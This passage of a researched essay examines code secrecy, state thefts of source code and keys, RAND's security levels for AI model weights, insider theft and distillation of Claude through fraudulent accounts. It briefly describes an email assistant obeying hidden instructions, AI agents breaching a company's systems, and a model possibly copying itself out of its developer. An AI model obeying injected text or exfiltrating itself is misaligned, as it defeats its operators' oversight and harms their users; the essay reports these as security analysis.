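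The British government disagreed with its health service. On 14 May, the Government Digital Service and the science department published *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, which tells public bodies to keep code open by default. The guidance accepts that publishing code gives attackers a modest advantage, which AI may increase, but it considers weak systems and slow repairs far more important. It also warns that a team may become less careful once its code is hidden. It says a team that wants an exception should write down who the attacker is, how publication would help them, and how harm would follow. If a team cannot keep a system patched, the guidance says it should fix that problem or retire the system.

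NHS England had presented the closure as temporary. Näder (2026), writing for the same campaign group, reports in *Public code does not stay public by itself* that about a third of the repositories in four NHS-related organisations disappeared from public view between May and late November. Without a published threat model, outsiders cannot tell which of these repositories, if any, deserved an exception.

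The worry behind the closure had some basis. In November the security company ControlPlane reported finding leaked credentials and other flaws in the British government's public code, according to Kobie (2026), in *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases*. But hiding the code leaves a leaked credential valid, so the government still has to replace it. Closing a repository for a few weeks while a team repairs known flaws is easier to defend, for the same reason that Microsoft was right to wait until the patch was ready before publishing its broken protocol.

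### From source code to weights

An open-weight system includes ordinary software, such as the program that loads the weights and passes questions to the model. Experience with Linux applies directly to this software. It can contain bugs like Heartbleed, and outsiders can correct them line by line.

Attackers can exploit faults in a model's weights as they can in source code, but defenders can't fix those faults by correcting a line. For example, an assistant that reads a company's email might obey instructions that a stranger has hidden in a message. If the assistant uses an open-weight model, the stranger can practise on a private copy for as long as they like without the company noticing. Defenders can test their own copy and should find many of the same faults. They can then filter the assistant's input, restrict what it may do, or train the model further and test whether the change has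 damaged something else.

Publishing weights may therefore speed up attacks more than repairs, as in the example where defenders gained a factor of 4 and attackers a factor of 10. Those numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for weights. If publication attracted many more defenders, it could speed up repairs more than attacks.

AI can reconstruct something close to a compiled program's original source code, but model weights have no such original to recover. Supporters of open weights who cite Linux are relying on the fact that anyone can inspect and repair its code, but weights allow only limited inspection and repair.

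The analogy does not apply to misuse. Anderson's model assumes that a defender can remove the flaw, but nobody can repair a copy that belongs to the person misusing it.

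## What states have stolen from software makers, and what they gained

Since 2009, hackers working for states have broken into several large technology companies and taken source code, cryptographic keys and details of unfixed flaws. Zuckerberg was thinking of such espionage when he argued that closing AI models would not keep them from America's adversaries. He was right that spies often get in, but their gains depended on what they took.

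Companies' accounts of these thefts need careful reading, because an intruder who "accessed" source code may only have opened some files on the company's system. An intruder who copied the code can study it for years after losing access.

### Google and RSA, 2009 to 2011

Operation Aurora was a hacking campaign against Google and more than two dozen other companies. The intruders used a flaw in Microsoft's Internet Explorer to take over the computers of employees who followed a link. Google noticed them in mid-December 2009, some months after the campaign began. In January 2010 Google announced that the intruders had stolen intellectual property and accessed some Gmail accounts, and that the attack had come from China. It published little of its evidence.

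According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the intruders looked for the source code of login systems, the engineers who worked on it, and the places where companies kept the keys that protect users' logins. The Board, a panel of officials and private experts that investigated major cyberattacks for the American government, also says the group is known for forging login credentials to read particular people's email. Source code may have helped the intruders find the keys or understand how to use them, but the public evidence doesn't establish whether it did.

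In 2011 intruders got into RSA, a security company, by emailing its employees an infected spreadsheet. Tens of millions of people used RSA's SecurID tokens, small devices that show a new login code every minute. RSA's staff noticed the intrusion while it was under way, but too late to stop the thieves from copying secret keys that generate the codes. RSA blamed a nation state, and security researchers later linked the theft to the group behind Aurora. That June RSA confirmed that attackers had used the stolen information against the arms maker Lockheed Martin, and it offered to replace customers' tokens.

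### Microsoft's source code, 2020 and 2024

In 2020 hackers hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a network management program made by the American company SolarWinds. Microsoft was among the customers that installed the compromised updates. On 31 December Microsoft (2020) reported that the intruders had used one employee account to view source code, but that the account did not have permission to change it.

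Seven weeks later, Microsoft (2021) reported that the intruders had opened only a few files in most of the repositories, where programmers store code. But they had also downloaded code for parts of Azure, its cloud service; Exchange, its email system; and Intune, which manages companies' devices. They opened the first file in late November, and Microsoft noticed unusual activity in December, so they went undetected for a few weeks at most.

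The intruders who copied code from Microsoft used search terms that suggested they were looking for passwords and keys that programmers had left in it. Microsoft checked and found none that still worked. In April 2021 the American government blamed the intrusion on Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. Nobody has publicly tied a later attack to the stolen code.

After the breach, Microsoft said that its products do not depend on secret source code to be secure, and that its engineers assume attackers know the code. This is Kerckhoffs's principle. It differs sharply from Allchin's testimony of 2002, but it fits Microsoft's practice of showing Windows code to foreign governments. CPO Magazine's *Software Giant Admits That SolarWinds Hackers Viewed Microsoft Source Code* objected that Microsoft still closely guards the code of its best-known products. A company can guard its code without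 relying on secrecy for security, since it may have commercial reasons for secrecy or want an extra obstacle for attackers. But Microsoft had just lost control of some of its code, so it also had an obvious reason to play down the loss.

The same Russian group, which Microsoft now calls Midnight Blizzard, returned in late November 2023. It tried a few common passwords on many accounts, a technique called password spraying, and got into an old test account whose permissions extended to corporate email. Microsoft noticed about seven weeks later, on 12 January 2024. By then the intruders had copied messages and documents belonging to senior executives and to security and legal staff, apparently to find out what Microsoft knew about the group.

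On 19 January, Microsoft (2024) said it had no evidence that the group had accessed source code. On 8 March, Microsoft (2024) reported that the group had used information from the stolen emails to get into some source code repositories and internal systems. Microsoft dated the March evidence to "recent weeks", so both statements may have been accurate at the time. The March statement does not say whether the intruders copied any code.

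Some of the stolen emails contained passwords or other secrets that customers had shared with Microsoft. Others were correspondence with federal agencies, according to *ED 24-02* (2024), an emergency order from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects American civilian government networks.

Security specialists disagreed about which part of the theft mattered most. In SC Media's *Microsoft says Russia-backed Midnight Blizzard accessed its source code*, Ken Westin of Panther Labs said it was the source code, because attackers can search it for new flaws or try to plant their own. John Bambenek, a consultant, thought attackers naturally go for credentials. Microsoft's account fits Bambenek's view better, since the group was looking for credentials when it searched code in 2020 and used credentials to gain access to code in 2024.

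### One signing key, 2023

When someone logs in to email on the web, the provider's identity system issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key. The mail server checks the signature instead of asking for the password again, so anyone who has the signing key can forge a token in another person's name.

In 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 had a Microsoft signing key. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and meant to retire it in March 2021. It should not have worked for business or government accounts, but a flaw in how Microsoft's software checked signatures allowed it to. With both the key and the flaw, the group could open essentially any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service.

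How the group got the key remains unknown. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, including a dishonest insider and a quantum computer able to break the encryption. In *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (September 2023), Microsoft favoured the explanation that a failing computer had saved a copy of its memory with the key inside, and that the group had found the file after taking over an engineer's account in 2021. Microsoft had no evidence that such a file existed. It realised this soon after publication and told the Board in November, but didn't correct the post until March 2024.

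The intruders were reading mail by 15 May 2023, and perhaps earlier, since Microsoft's logs went back only 30 days. State Department analysts noticed a month later through an alarm they had written, called "Big Yellow Taxi", that detected unusual access to mailboxes. The alarm relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a more expensive licence, which few other victims had.

Microsoft attributed the intrusion to a group based in China after recognising the servers the intruders used. American investigators obtained a copy of the disk from a server the group had rented. Google linked Operation Aurora to at least one entity tied to the group.

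This theft has the best-documented consequences of any described here. Storm-0558 entered mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Shortly before the secretary of state visited Beijing, it broke into the email accounts of the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the American ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns.

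In late June Microsoft invalidated the key. Almost immediately the group began sending phishing emails to regain access to the same mailboxes, a sign that it had lost its easy access. Replacing the key also helped Microsoft count the victims, because its own systems no longer used the old key and any new pass signed with it had to be a forgery.

The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". Microsoft had replaced its consumer keys by hand, and infrequently, until it stopped in 2021 after a replacement contributed to a major outage. It had no alert to tell staff when a key was old, and it lacked protections that other cloud companies had. Its keys had become too hard to change, contrary to Kerckhoffs's requirement that keys be easy to change. Publishing or hiding source code would have made little difference to that failure.

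### F5 and its list of unfixed flaws, 2025

The Seattle company F5 makes BIG-IP, a family of products that direct internet traffic to an organisation's servers and screen it for attacks. F5's customers include government agencies and 85 per cent of the Fortune 500. A serious flaw in BIG-IP can let an attacker into the network behind it.

The intruders seem to have entered through F5's own copy of BIG-IP. Claims Journal (2025) reports, citing unnamed people whom F5 had briefed, that the intruders got in in late 2023 through F5 software that staff had left exposed to the internet, against the company's own advice to customers. They then did almost nothing for more than a year. One source called this a common tactic against companies that delete their logs after about a year, because by then the record of the break-in is gone.

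F5 found the intruders on 9 August 2025. It announced the breach on 15 October, after the Justice Department had ordered a delay, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *F5 Reveals Nation State Breach and Urges Immediate Patching* (2025). The intruders had downloaded parts of the BIG-IP source code, information about flaws that F5 was still working on, and configuration details for a small percentage of customers.

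F5 tried to reassure its customers about those flaws. It said in a regulatory filing that it knew of no undisclosed flaw that was critical or let attackers run their own code remotely, according to SiliconANGLE's *F5 says nation-state actor breached internal systems, stole BIG-IP development files* (2025). Arctic Wolf's *F5 BIG-IP Source Code Containing Undisclosed Vulnerabilities Stolen by Nation-State Threat Actor* reports that most of the flaws could only knock a device out of service. F5 also found no sign that anyone had tampered with its code.

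CISA took the theft more seriously than that description might suggest. On the day of the announcement, it issued Emergency Directive 26-01, which ordered federal civilian agencies to list their F5 products, check whether outsiders could reach the control panels, and install the main updates within a week. FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025) reproduces CISA's warning that access to the source code could give the thieves "a technical advantage". Microsoft, by contrast, claimed in 2020 that viewing its source code brought no extra risk. CISA's warning makes sense only if keeping the code private had made attacks on F5's products at least a little harder.

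The stolen list of flaws was a more urgent threat than the stolen source code. Michael Sikorski of the security company Palo Alto Networks told The Hacker News (2025) that a thief with only source code needs time to find something useful in it, but this one also had information about unpatched flaws. F5 disclosed 45 vulnerabilities that quarter, up from 6 the quarter before, and Sikorski inferred that it was hurrying to fix the ones the thieves knew about. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler, which counted 44, noted that scans had found more than 260,000 F5 systems exposed to the internet.

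F5 publicly blamed a "nation-state" without saying which one. Unnamed sources blamed China, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Potentially ‘catastrophic’ cyber firm breach blamed on China* (2025), and said F5 had sent customers a guide to finding Brickstorm, a malicious program that a Chinese group uses. China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless. The malware is a reasonable clue, but F5 and the American government have not published the evidence outsiders would need to check the accusation.

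Three weeks before F5's announcement, Google's investigators described other intrusions that used Brickstorm in *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025). They found that the hackers had logged in to companies' code stores with genuine credentials and downloaded whole repositories. Victims took 393 days on average to notice the intrusions, and by then many had lost the logs that would have shown how the hackers got in.

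Accounts of what these hackers do with the code vary in confidence. Yoder and colleagues wrote that stolen data could "potentially" help them develop zero-days. Doug Bienstock of Google said in Assured Intelligence (2025) that "we believe" they search the code for flaws in widely used business products. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported as fact that they do this and then break into the suppliers' customers. Google's wording is the safer guide, because its investigators do not link any particular attack to a flaw found in stolen code.

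Attackers have since exploited one BIG-IP flaw that F5 disclosed and patched in October 2025. F5 had thought the flaw could only put a device out of service. In March 2026 it learned that attackers were using the flaw to run code on devices without logging in, according to The Hacker News' *F5 BIG-IP APM Exploitation* (2026). F5 did not name the attackers, and no public evidence links them to the theft or shows that this flaw was on the stolen list.

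F5's October patch worked against the more serious attack, according to SecurityWeek's *F5 BIG-IP DoS Flaw Upgraded to Critical RCE*. But Benjamin Harris, who runs the security company watchTowr, said many administrators had probably given the patch low priority because of the flaw's original rating. F5's reassurance about the stolen flaws had also depended on such ratings, and at least one of its ratings from that month was wrong.

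### SharePoint and the partners with early warning, 2025

In July 2025 attackers broke into servers at more than 400 organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents. The victims included the agency that looks after America's nuclear weapons. The flaws were related to a pair that a researcher had demonstrated at a hacking contest in Berlin in May. Microsoft issued patches on 8 July, but they were incomplete, and it released better ones about two weeks later. It also found signs of attacks from 7 July.

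Microsoft blamed the attacks on SharePoint servers on three groups based in China, two of which it considered state-backed. China denied involvement. The attackers copied machine keys, which are secret values that a SharePoint server uses to check that the data it receives is genuine. An attacker with these keys could get back in even after the owner installed the patch, so Microsoft told customers to replace the keys as well.

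The attacks began so close to the patch that some researchers suspected a leak. Microsoft gives selected security companies details of flaws shortly before it releases patches, so they can prepare protection for their customers. Some of these partners were Chinese, and Chinese rules from 2021 require companies to report flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours. Microsoft had already expelled a Chinese partner in 2012 for leaking sample attack code.

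Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that Microsoft had restricted the scheme. Partners in countries that require such reports to the government, including China, would no longer receive sample attack code, only a general written description at the same time as the patch. Microsoft has not publicly confirmed a leak, and the timing does not prove one, because attackers could have found the flaws independently or worked from what they knew of the contest. The restriction was sensible either way, because details of a flaw are most valuable to an attacker in the days before the patch.

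### Thefts in 2026

Several companies lost source code in 2026, and some of the thieves were apparently ordinary criminals. In May, Microsoft's GitHub disclosed that hackers had copied its internal repositories, and said their claim of about 3,800 roughly matched its own findings. The hackers got in through a malicious extension for a popular code editor on an employee's computer. A criminal group called TeamPCP took credit and offered the data for sale, according to The Indian Express' *GitHub confirms hackers stole data from 3,800 internal repositories* (2026). GitHub said it had found and contained the compromise the day before announcing it.

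The security company Trellix reported that someone had gained access to part of its source code. It did not say who was responsible or how long they had had access, and it had found no evidence that anyone had exploited the code (The Hacker News, *Trellix Confirms Source Code Breach With Unauthorized Repository Access*, 2026). In October, hackers used stolen credentials to take source code and the personal data of 1,500 people from Meta (Kovacs, *Meta Says Hackers Took Code, Personal Data of 1,500 in GitHub Breach*, 2026). In November, the business software company SAP was investigating a similar case, in which hackers had reportedly altered code as well as copying it (Kovacs, *SAP Confirms Cyberattack, Source Code Reportedly Compromised*, 2026). Altering code is potentially worse, because a company's customers may install whatever an intruder has added.

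The clearest state-linked case of the year, the March attack on axios, involved no secret code. Mandiant, Google's security subsidiary, attributed the attack to suspected North Korean hackers, who controlled a developer's account for about three hours. *North Korean hackers bug software used by thousands of US companies* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that one security company had already counted about 135 infected devices at roughly 12 companies, and that investigators expected the hackers to use the access to steal cryptocurrency.

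### Which stolen secrets did documented damage

The table leaves out the criminal thefts of 2026, because their consequences are still unclear.

| Type of secret | Case | Seen or copied | Publicly documented use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys | RSA, 2011 | Copied | Attack on Lockheed Martin |
| Keys | Storm-0558, 2023 | In the group's hands, by an unknown route | Forged passes to mailboxes at 22 organisations |
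| Keys | SharePoint, 2025 | Copied from customers' servers | A way back in after the patch |
| Credentials in email | Microsoft, 2024 | Copied | Access to source code and internal systems |
| Unfixed flaws | F5, 2025 | Copied | None linked to the theft |
| Unfixed flaws | SharePoint, 2025 | Leak suspected, not proved | Attacks on more than 400 organisations, if there was a leak |
| Source code | Microsoft, 2020 | Parts copied | None |
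| Source code | Microsoft, 2024 | Accessed; copying not reported | None |
| Source code | F5, 2025 | Parts copied | None linked to the theft |

Stolen keys and passwords have done more documented damage than stolen source code. It is plausible but unproven that stolen lists of unfixed flaws have too. Sikorski pointed out that such a list saves a thief the work of searching for flaws, but no public evidence connects F5's list with an attack, and the SharePoint leak is still only suspected.

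Investigators are also much more likely to notice the use of a stolen key than the use of stolen code. A forged pass carries the key's signature, which is how Microsoft could count Storm-0558's victims. An attack through a flaw found in stolen code looks the same as an attack through a flaw found any other way.

The absence of documented cases proves little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose spies found ten usable flaws in stolen code and exploited all of them. If defenders notice one in three of these attacks, and can trace one in twenty of the attacks they notice back to the theft, each flaw has a 1 in 60 chance of producing a documented case. The chance that none of the ten does is (59/60)^10, or about 85 per cent. The public record would then usually look as it does now, even though the code had been very useful to the thieves.

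Anderson's model gives a reason to expect that thieves make some undetected use of stolen code, because having the code speeds up their search for flaws without helping outside defenders. Stolen code may therefore be less safe from the thief than public code would be. The company can reduce this risk by searching its own code harder once it discovers the theft, but victims of the Brickstorm hackers typically took more than a year to discover the intrusion.

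Microsoft could end Storm-0558's access by invalidating one key, but an AI company has no such remedy for stolen weights.

### What theft implies about the worth of secrecy

These cases show that a company cannot safely rely on secrecy alone. Microsoft and F5 both had large security teams, and F5 sells security products, but intruders still got into both. A product that was safe only while its source code stayed private would have become unsafe when the intruders copied the code, perhaps a year before the company knew.

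Secrecy still has some value. If F5 had published its list of unfixed flaws, any criminal could have used it at once. As far as anyone knows, only one group got the list, and F5 had 67 days to prepare patches between finding the intruders and announcing the breach. But keeping the breach secret also meant that most customers did not know during that time that a hostile state might have a list of ways to attack them, so they had no particular reason to disconnect exposed devices.

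The value of secrecy also depends on how many people can steal the secret. In the best-documented cases, the thieves belonged to a few patient, government-backed groups. If only such groups can steal source code, secrecy still keeps it from everyone else. But their methods were not always sophisticated. Midnight Blizzard guessed a password, and F5's intruders reportedly used a system that its staff had failed to secure. The theft from GitHub suggests that criminals can now copy source code from a well-defended company, and criminals who sell what they steal spread it further than a spy agency would.

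These cases are also not enough to work out how often secrecy fails. Companies rarely announce attempts that they stopped, which makes secrecy look weaker than it is, but they also cannot announce thefts they never noticed, which has the opposite effect. There could be many unnoticed thefts, since the Brickstorm hackers often stayed in their victims' systems for longer than the victims kept logs. A company with one year of records might find no trace of a theft that happened two years ago.

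## Can AI companies keep their models secret, and for how long?

AI companies can probably protect their models' weights from ordinary criminals, but not from a leading intelligence service that makes stealing them a priority. Even a company that never loses its weights cannot stop rivals from learning from its model's answers. Open-weight models have recently come close to the best closed ones within about half a year. The value of secrecy therefore depends on how many months it lasts and what people do in that time.

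### Five classes of attacker and five levels of protection

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists 38 attack vectors, or ways for a thief to get closer to a model's weights. It draws on interviews with more than 30 experts from government, security companies and AI developers. Many of the vectors are familiar, such as exploiting outdated software, cracking passwords or bribing an employee. Only a state would attempt others, such as seizing the building with soldiers. The researchers included a vector if they found evidence of its use, or if several experts knew of secret cases or thought it likely to work soon. Some vectors cost very little to use. For example, a USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device sells for $180.

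Strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for weak protection against another. Guarding a data centre does little good if a researcher keeps a second copy of the weights on an ordinary server.

RAND also sorted attackers into five classes by their skill, money and time. Each of its security levels, SL1 to SL5, describes the protection a company needs against the class with the same number.

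| Level | Attackers it should stop | What they can put into one operation | Examples of the protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor login, regular updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights kept on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and dishonest employees | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
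| SL4 | Most operations by leading spy agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | Weights stored on a completely isolated network |

Dishonest employees belong in the third class because they start with access to the company's systems, although they have far less money than a gang. At SL4 and above, a company has to assume that the attacker has a stock of zero-days and may be years ahead of public knowledge. It can't rely on software alone for its most important protections, so it builds them into hardware and adds several independent layers in case one fails.

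The limit on outgoing data works because the file is large. Suppose a model's weights fill two terabytes. An intruder with a connection of one gigabit per second could copy them in about four and a half hours. If hardware holds all outgoing traffic to ten megabits per second, copying them takes more than 18 days, which gives the company that long to notice. A thief could cut this to less than five days by rounding off the weights to shrink the file to a quarter of its size, but the model would perform somewhat worse. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others said they would seriously disrupt legitimate work and fail to stop thieves.

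RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts mostly agreed on the two lowest levels but disagreed widely about the highest ones. A few believed the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

RAND's estimates of what attackers can do describe a single operation, but a determined state can try again. Suppose, for illustration, that a spy agency makes four attempts a year, each with a 10 per cent chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the weights are still secret is 81 per cent (0.9^2) after six months, 66 per cent after a year and 28 per cent after three years. Real attempts are not independent, because a company can learn from the ones it notices. Still, security good enough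 to protect a six-month lead may be much too weak for a secret that must last a decade.

### Why know-how is harder to guard than a file

A company also has to protect its algorithmic insights, the methods it uses to train and run its models. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's scheme to cover these insights, drawing on a workshop and follow-up interviews with 20 experts. They listed 44 attack vectors, most of them from the earlier study. Six were specific to algorithmic insights, including getting a researcher to reveal a secret in conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and learning from former employees.

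A company can put its weights on a few servers and monitor them all, but its methods are spread across code, documents, chat messages and the memories of its staff. A thief needs hours or days to copy two terabytes of weights, but can learn an idea in a few minutes. The experts pointed out that even a discovery as important as the attention mechanism, the central idea in most language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The most valuable ideas aren't always the most complicated, so a company can't count on complexity to protect them.

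Amateurs can exploit several of these vectors because they depend on the company's own mistakes, such as staff leaving passwords exposed or saying too much at a conference. The company's AI tools are a newer risk. A coding assistant that can read all of the company's code may show employees secrets they weren't meant to see.

The main defence is compartmentalisation, dividing up secrets so that nobody knows more than their work requires. At the second level this is an informal habit. At the fourth, the company restricts its employees' foreign travel, makes them report personal relationships, and plants false information so that it can trace leaks. At the fifth, staff might have to live on site, and nobody who works in one of the most secret compartments may enter another. Such rules slow the research they protect, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas.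 The experts broadly agreed about how much protection the strictest measures give and how serious their drawbacks are, but not about whether the protection justifies the drawbacks.

Stolen weights give a thief a single model that can be used immediately, while a stolen training method can be used in every later model, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to train one. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer that stole a year's worth of unpublished methods could train an equally good model with roughly a third of the computing power.

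A terrorist group might do great harm with stolen weights but could do little with a training method. A government that already has large data centres might prefer the method, as Aschenbrenner argued. An expert who studies stolen weights can also work out some of the methods used to train the model. Other developers may discover the same methods independently, sometimes within weeks.

### How well companies protected their models in 2026

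*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from mid-2026, put the leading AI companies at roughly SL3. This is one author's judgement, and companies publish too little for outsiders to check it. If it is right, the leading companies can probably stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees, but not the standard operations of a leading spy agency.

Some of their defences go further. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it allowed only approved programs to run, which is an SL4 measure. It also limited how fast data could leave its network, but it enforced the limit at the network level, while SL4 requires enforcement in hardware.

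The essay's author worries most about models that companies use only internally. These may be more capable than any model on sale. Some are not trained to refuse harmful requests, because researchers need such versions to test what the model can do, and some can reach the systems on which the company trains other models. A thief who got one would have something more dangerous than the product whose safeguards the company advertises. A model might even try to copy itself out of the company. The author found little in companies' published safety policies about how they would protect these models.

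In March 2026 a misconfigured publishing system revealed information about Claude Mythos Preview before Anthropic meant to announce it. Later that month Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. In April, on the day Anthropic launched Project Glasswing for selected defenders, an unauthorised group reportedly reached Mythos Preview itself through a contractor's access.

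The April breach let outsiders use a model that Anthropic thought too dangerous for general release. But using a model through someone else's account is different from having its weights, because the company can close the account.

### Leaks, intrusions and a dishonest engineer

In 2024 RAND counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, whose weights had leaked beyond recovery. The clear case was Meta's first Llama model, which leaked in March 2023. The arguable one was a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024 and blamed an employee of an early customer. Both developers had given copies to other people, and the leaks seem to have come from those recipients rather than from break-ins.

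In the best-known intrusion at OpenAI, early in 2023, a hacker got into its internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. OpenAI told its staff that April but not the public, because it believed that no customer data was missing and that the hacker was a private individual. The intrusion became public in July 2024 only because people told a New York Times reporter about it. The Times reported that the hacker had read employees' discussions but had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds its models.

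The most thoroughly documented theft from an AI developer was committed by Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's own AI chips, the network cards that connect its machines, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. He did not take any model weights. The 2024 indictment alleged that pasting text into a notes program on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading those helped him avoid detection.

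While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document he circulated in November 2023, which said that his company had experience with Google's platform and needed only to "replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors alleged that while Ding was in China, an intern used his identity card to make him appear to be at the office.

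In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The trade-secret convictions stood. Prosecutors wanted nearly six years in prison (Atkins, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*, 2026), but on 1 September the judge sentenced him to 12 months less a day. He must also serve two years of supervised release and pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to NDTV Profit.

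Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The court's findings therefore don't support citing Ding as proof that China's government steals AI secrets. The case is better evidence of how much one employee can take. The judge who acquitted him of espionage called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Even so, Ding kept uploading secrets for almost a year from a company with one of the strongest security teams in the industry.

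Two more cases followed in October 2026. In one, police arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October, whom the authorities accuse of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026) reported that the company had seen no sign that anyone accessed model weights. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng. A recorder could have captured plans and methods, though not a weights file. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put surveillance on their list for this reason.

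In the other case, researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) reported that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of its bug bounty program. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

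If Anthropic's account is correct, the barrier between its office systems and its weights held. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect to find know-how in internal messages, among other places, so an intruder could learn something valuable from those messages without getting near the weights.

### Has a state stolen a leading model?

By early December 2026, no company or government had publicly confirmed that a state had stolen the weights of a leading closed model. The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no theft has happened. A spy agency has no reason to publish a stolen model, since that would alert the victim and give the model to the agency's other rivals. The victim may not know about the theft. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. If someone initially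 thought there was a 30 per cent chance that a state had stolen a leading model, and expected one in ten such thefts to become public, the lack of a confirmed case should lower their estimate only to about 28 per cent.

However, the behaviour of Chinese AI companies is weak evidence that they don't have the weights of closed American models. American developers accuse several of them of using thousands of fake accounts to collect answers from these models. A company that had the weights would have little need to do this. But a spy agency might not share stolen weights with its own country's companies, so this is weaker evidence about what the state has.

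### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher a great many questions, stores the answers, and adjusts the student's weights until the student is more likely to give the same answers. If the teacher answers a question *x* with the words *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, the training tries to reduce the quantity

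loss = −Σ log *q*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

where *q* is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next word. If the student gives that word a probability of 10 per cent, it adds 2.3 to the loss. At 90 per cent it adds only 0.1. Developers train language models on human writing in the same way, so distillation needs no special equipment.

A company that owns both the teacher and student models can copy more efficiently because it can see the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next word. An ordinary customer usually sees only the words the teacher outputs. But a customer can also use the teacher to grade the student's answers, then train the student to get higher grades.

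Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, is common and often legitimate. AI companies use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic objects to rivals distilling Claude in breach of its terms. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

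Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It said companies including DeepSeek and MiniMax had used resellers to copy Claude, and that these resellers ran large networks of accounts, one with more than 20,000 at a time, and mixed the copying requests with those of other customers. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. DeepSeek had Claude write out the step-by-step reasoning behind finished answers and grade other answers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

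The White House issued a memorandum in April 2026 warning foreign organisations about industrial-scale efforts to harvest American AI systems, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft*. Anthropic then claimed that a much larger company, the Chinese technology group Alibaba, had ignored the warning. In a letter of 10 June to two senators, it accused operators linked to Alibaba and its AI laboratory Qwen of using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude. The alleged campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*.

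Those figures work out at about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy office worker might have, which makes such campaigns hard to spot. Only the pattern across accounts would look suspicious, such as thousands of them sending versions of the same request. However, some accounts may have been much more active than the average.

### What the accused companies say

Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The rebuttal in their article comes from Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who does not speak for Alibaba. He called distillation a widely used technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Separately, Alibaba is challenging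 in court the Pentagon's June decision to list it as a Chinese military company.

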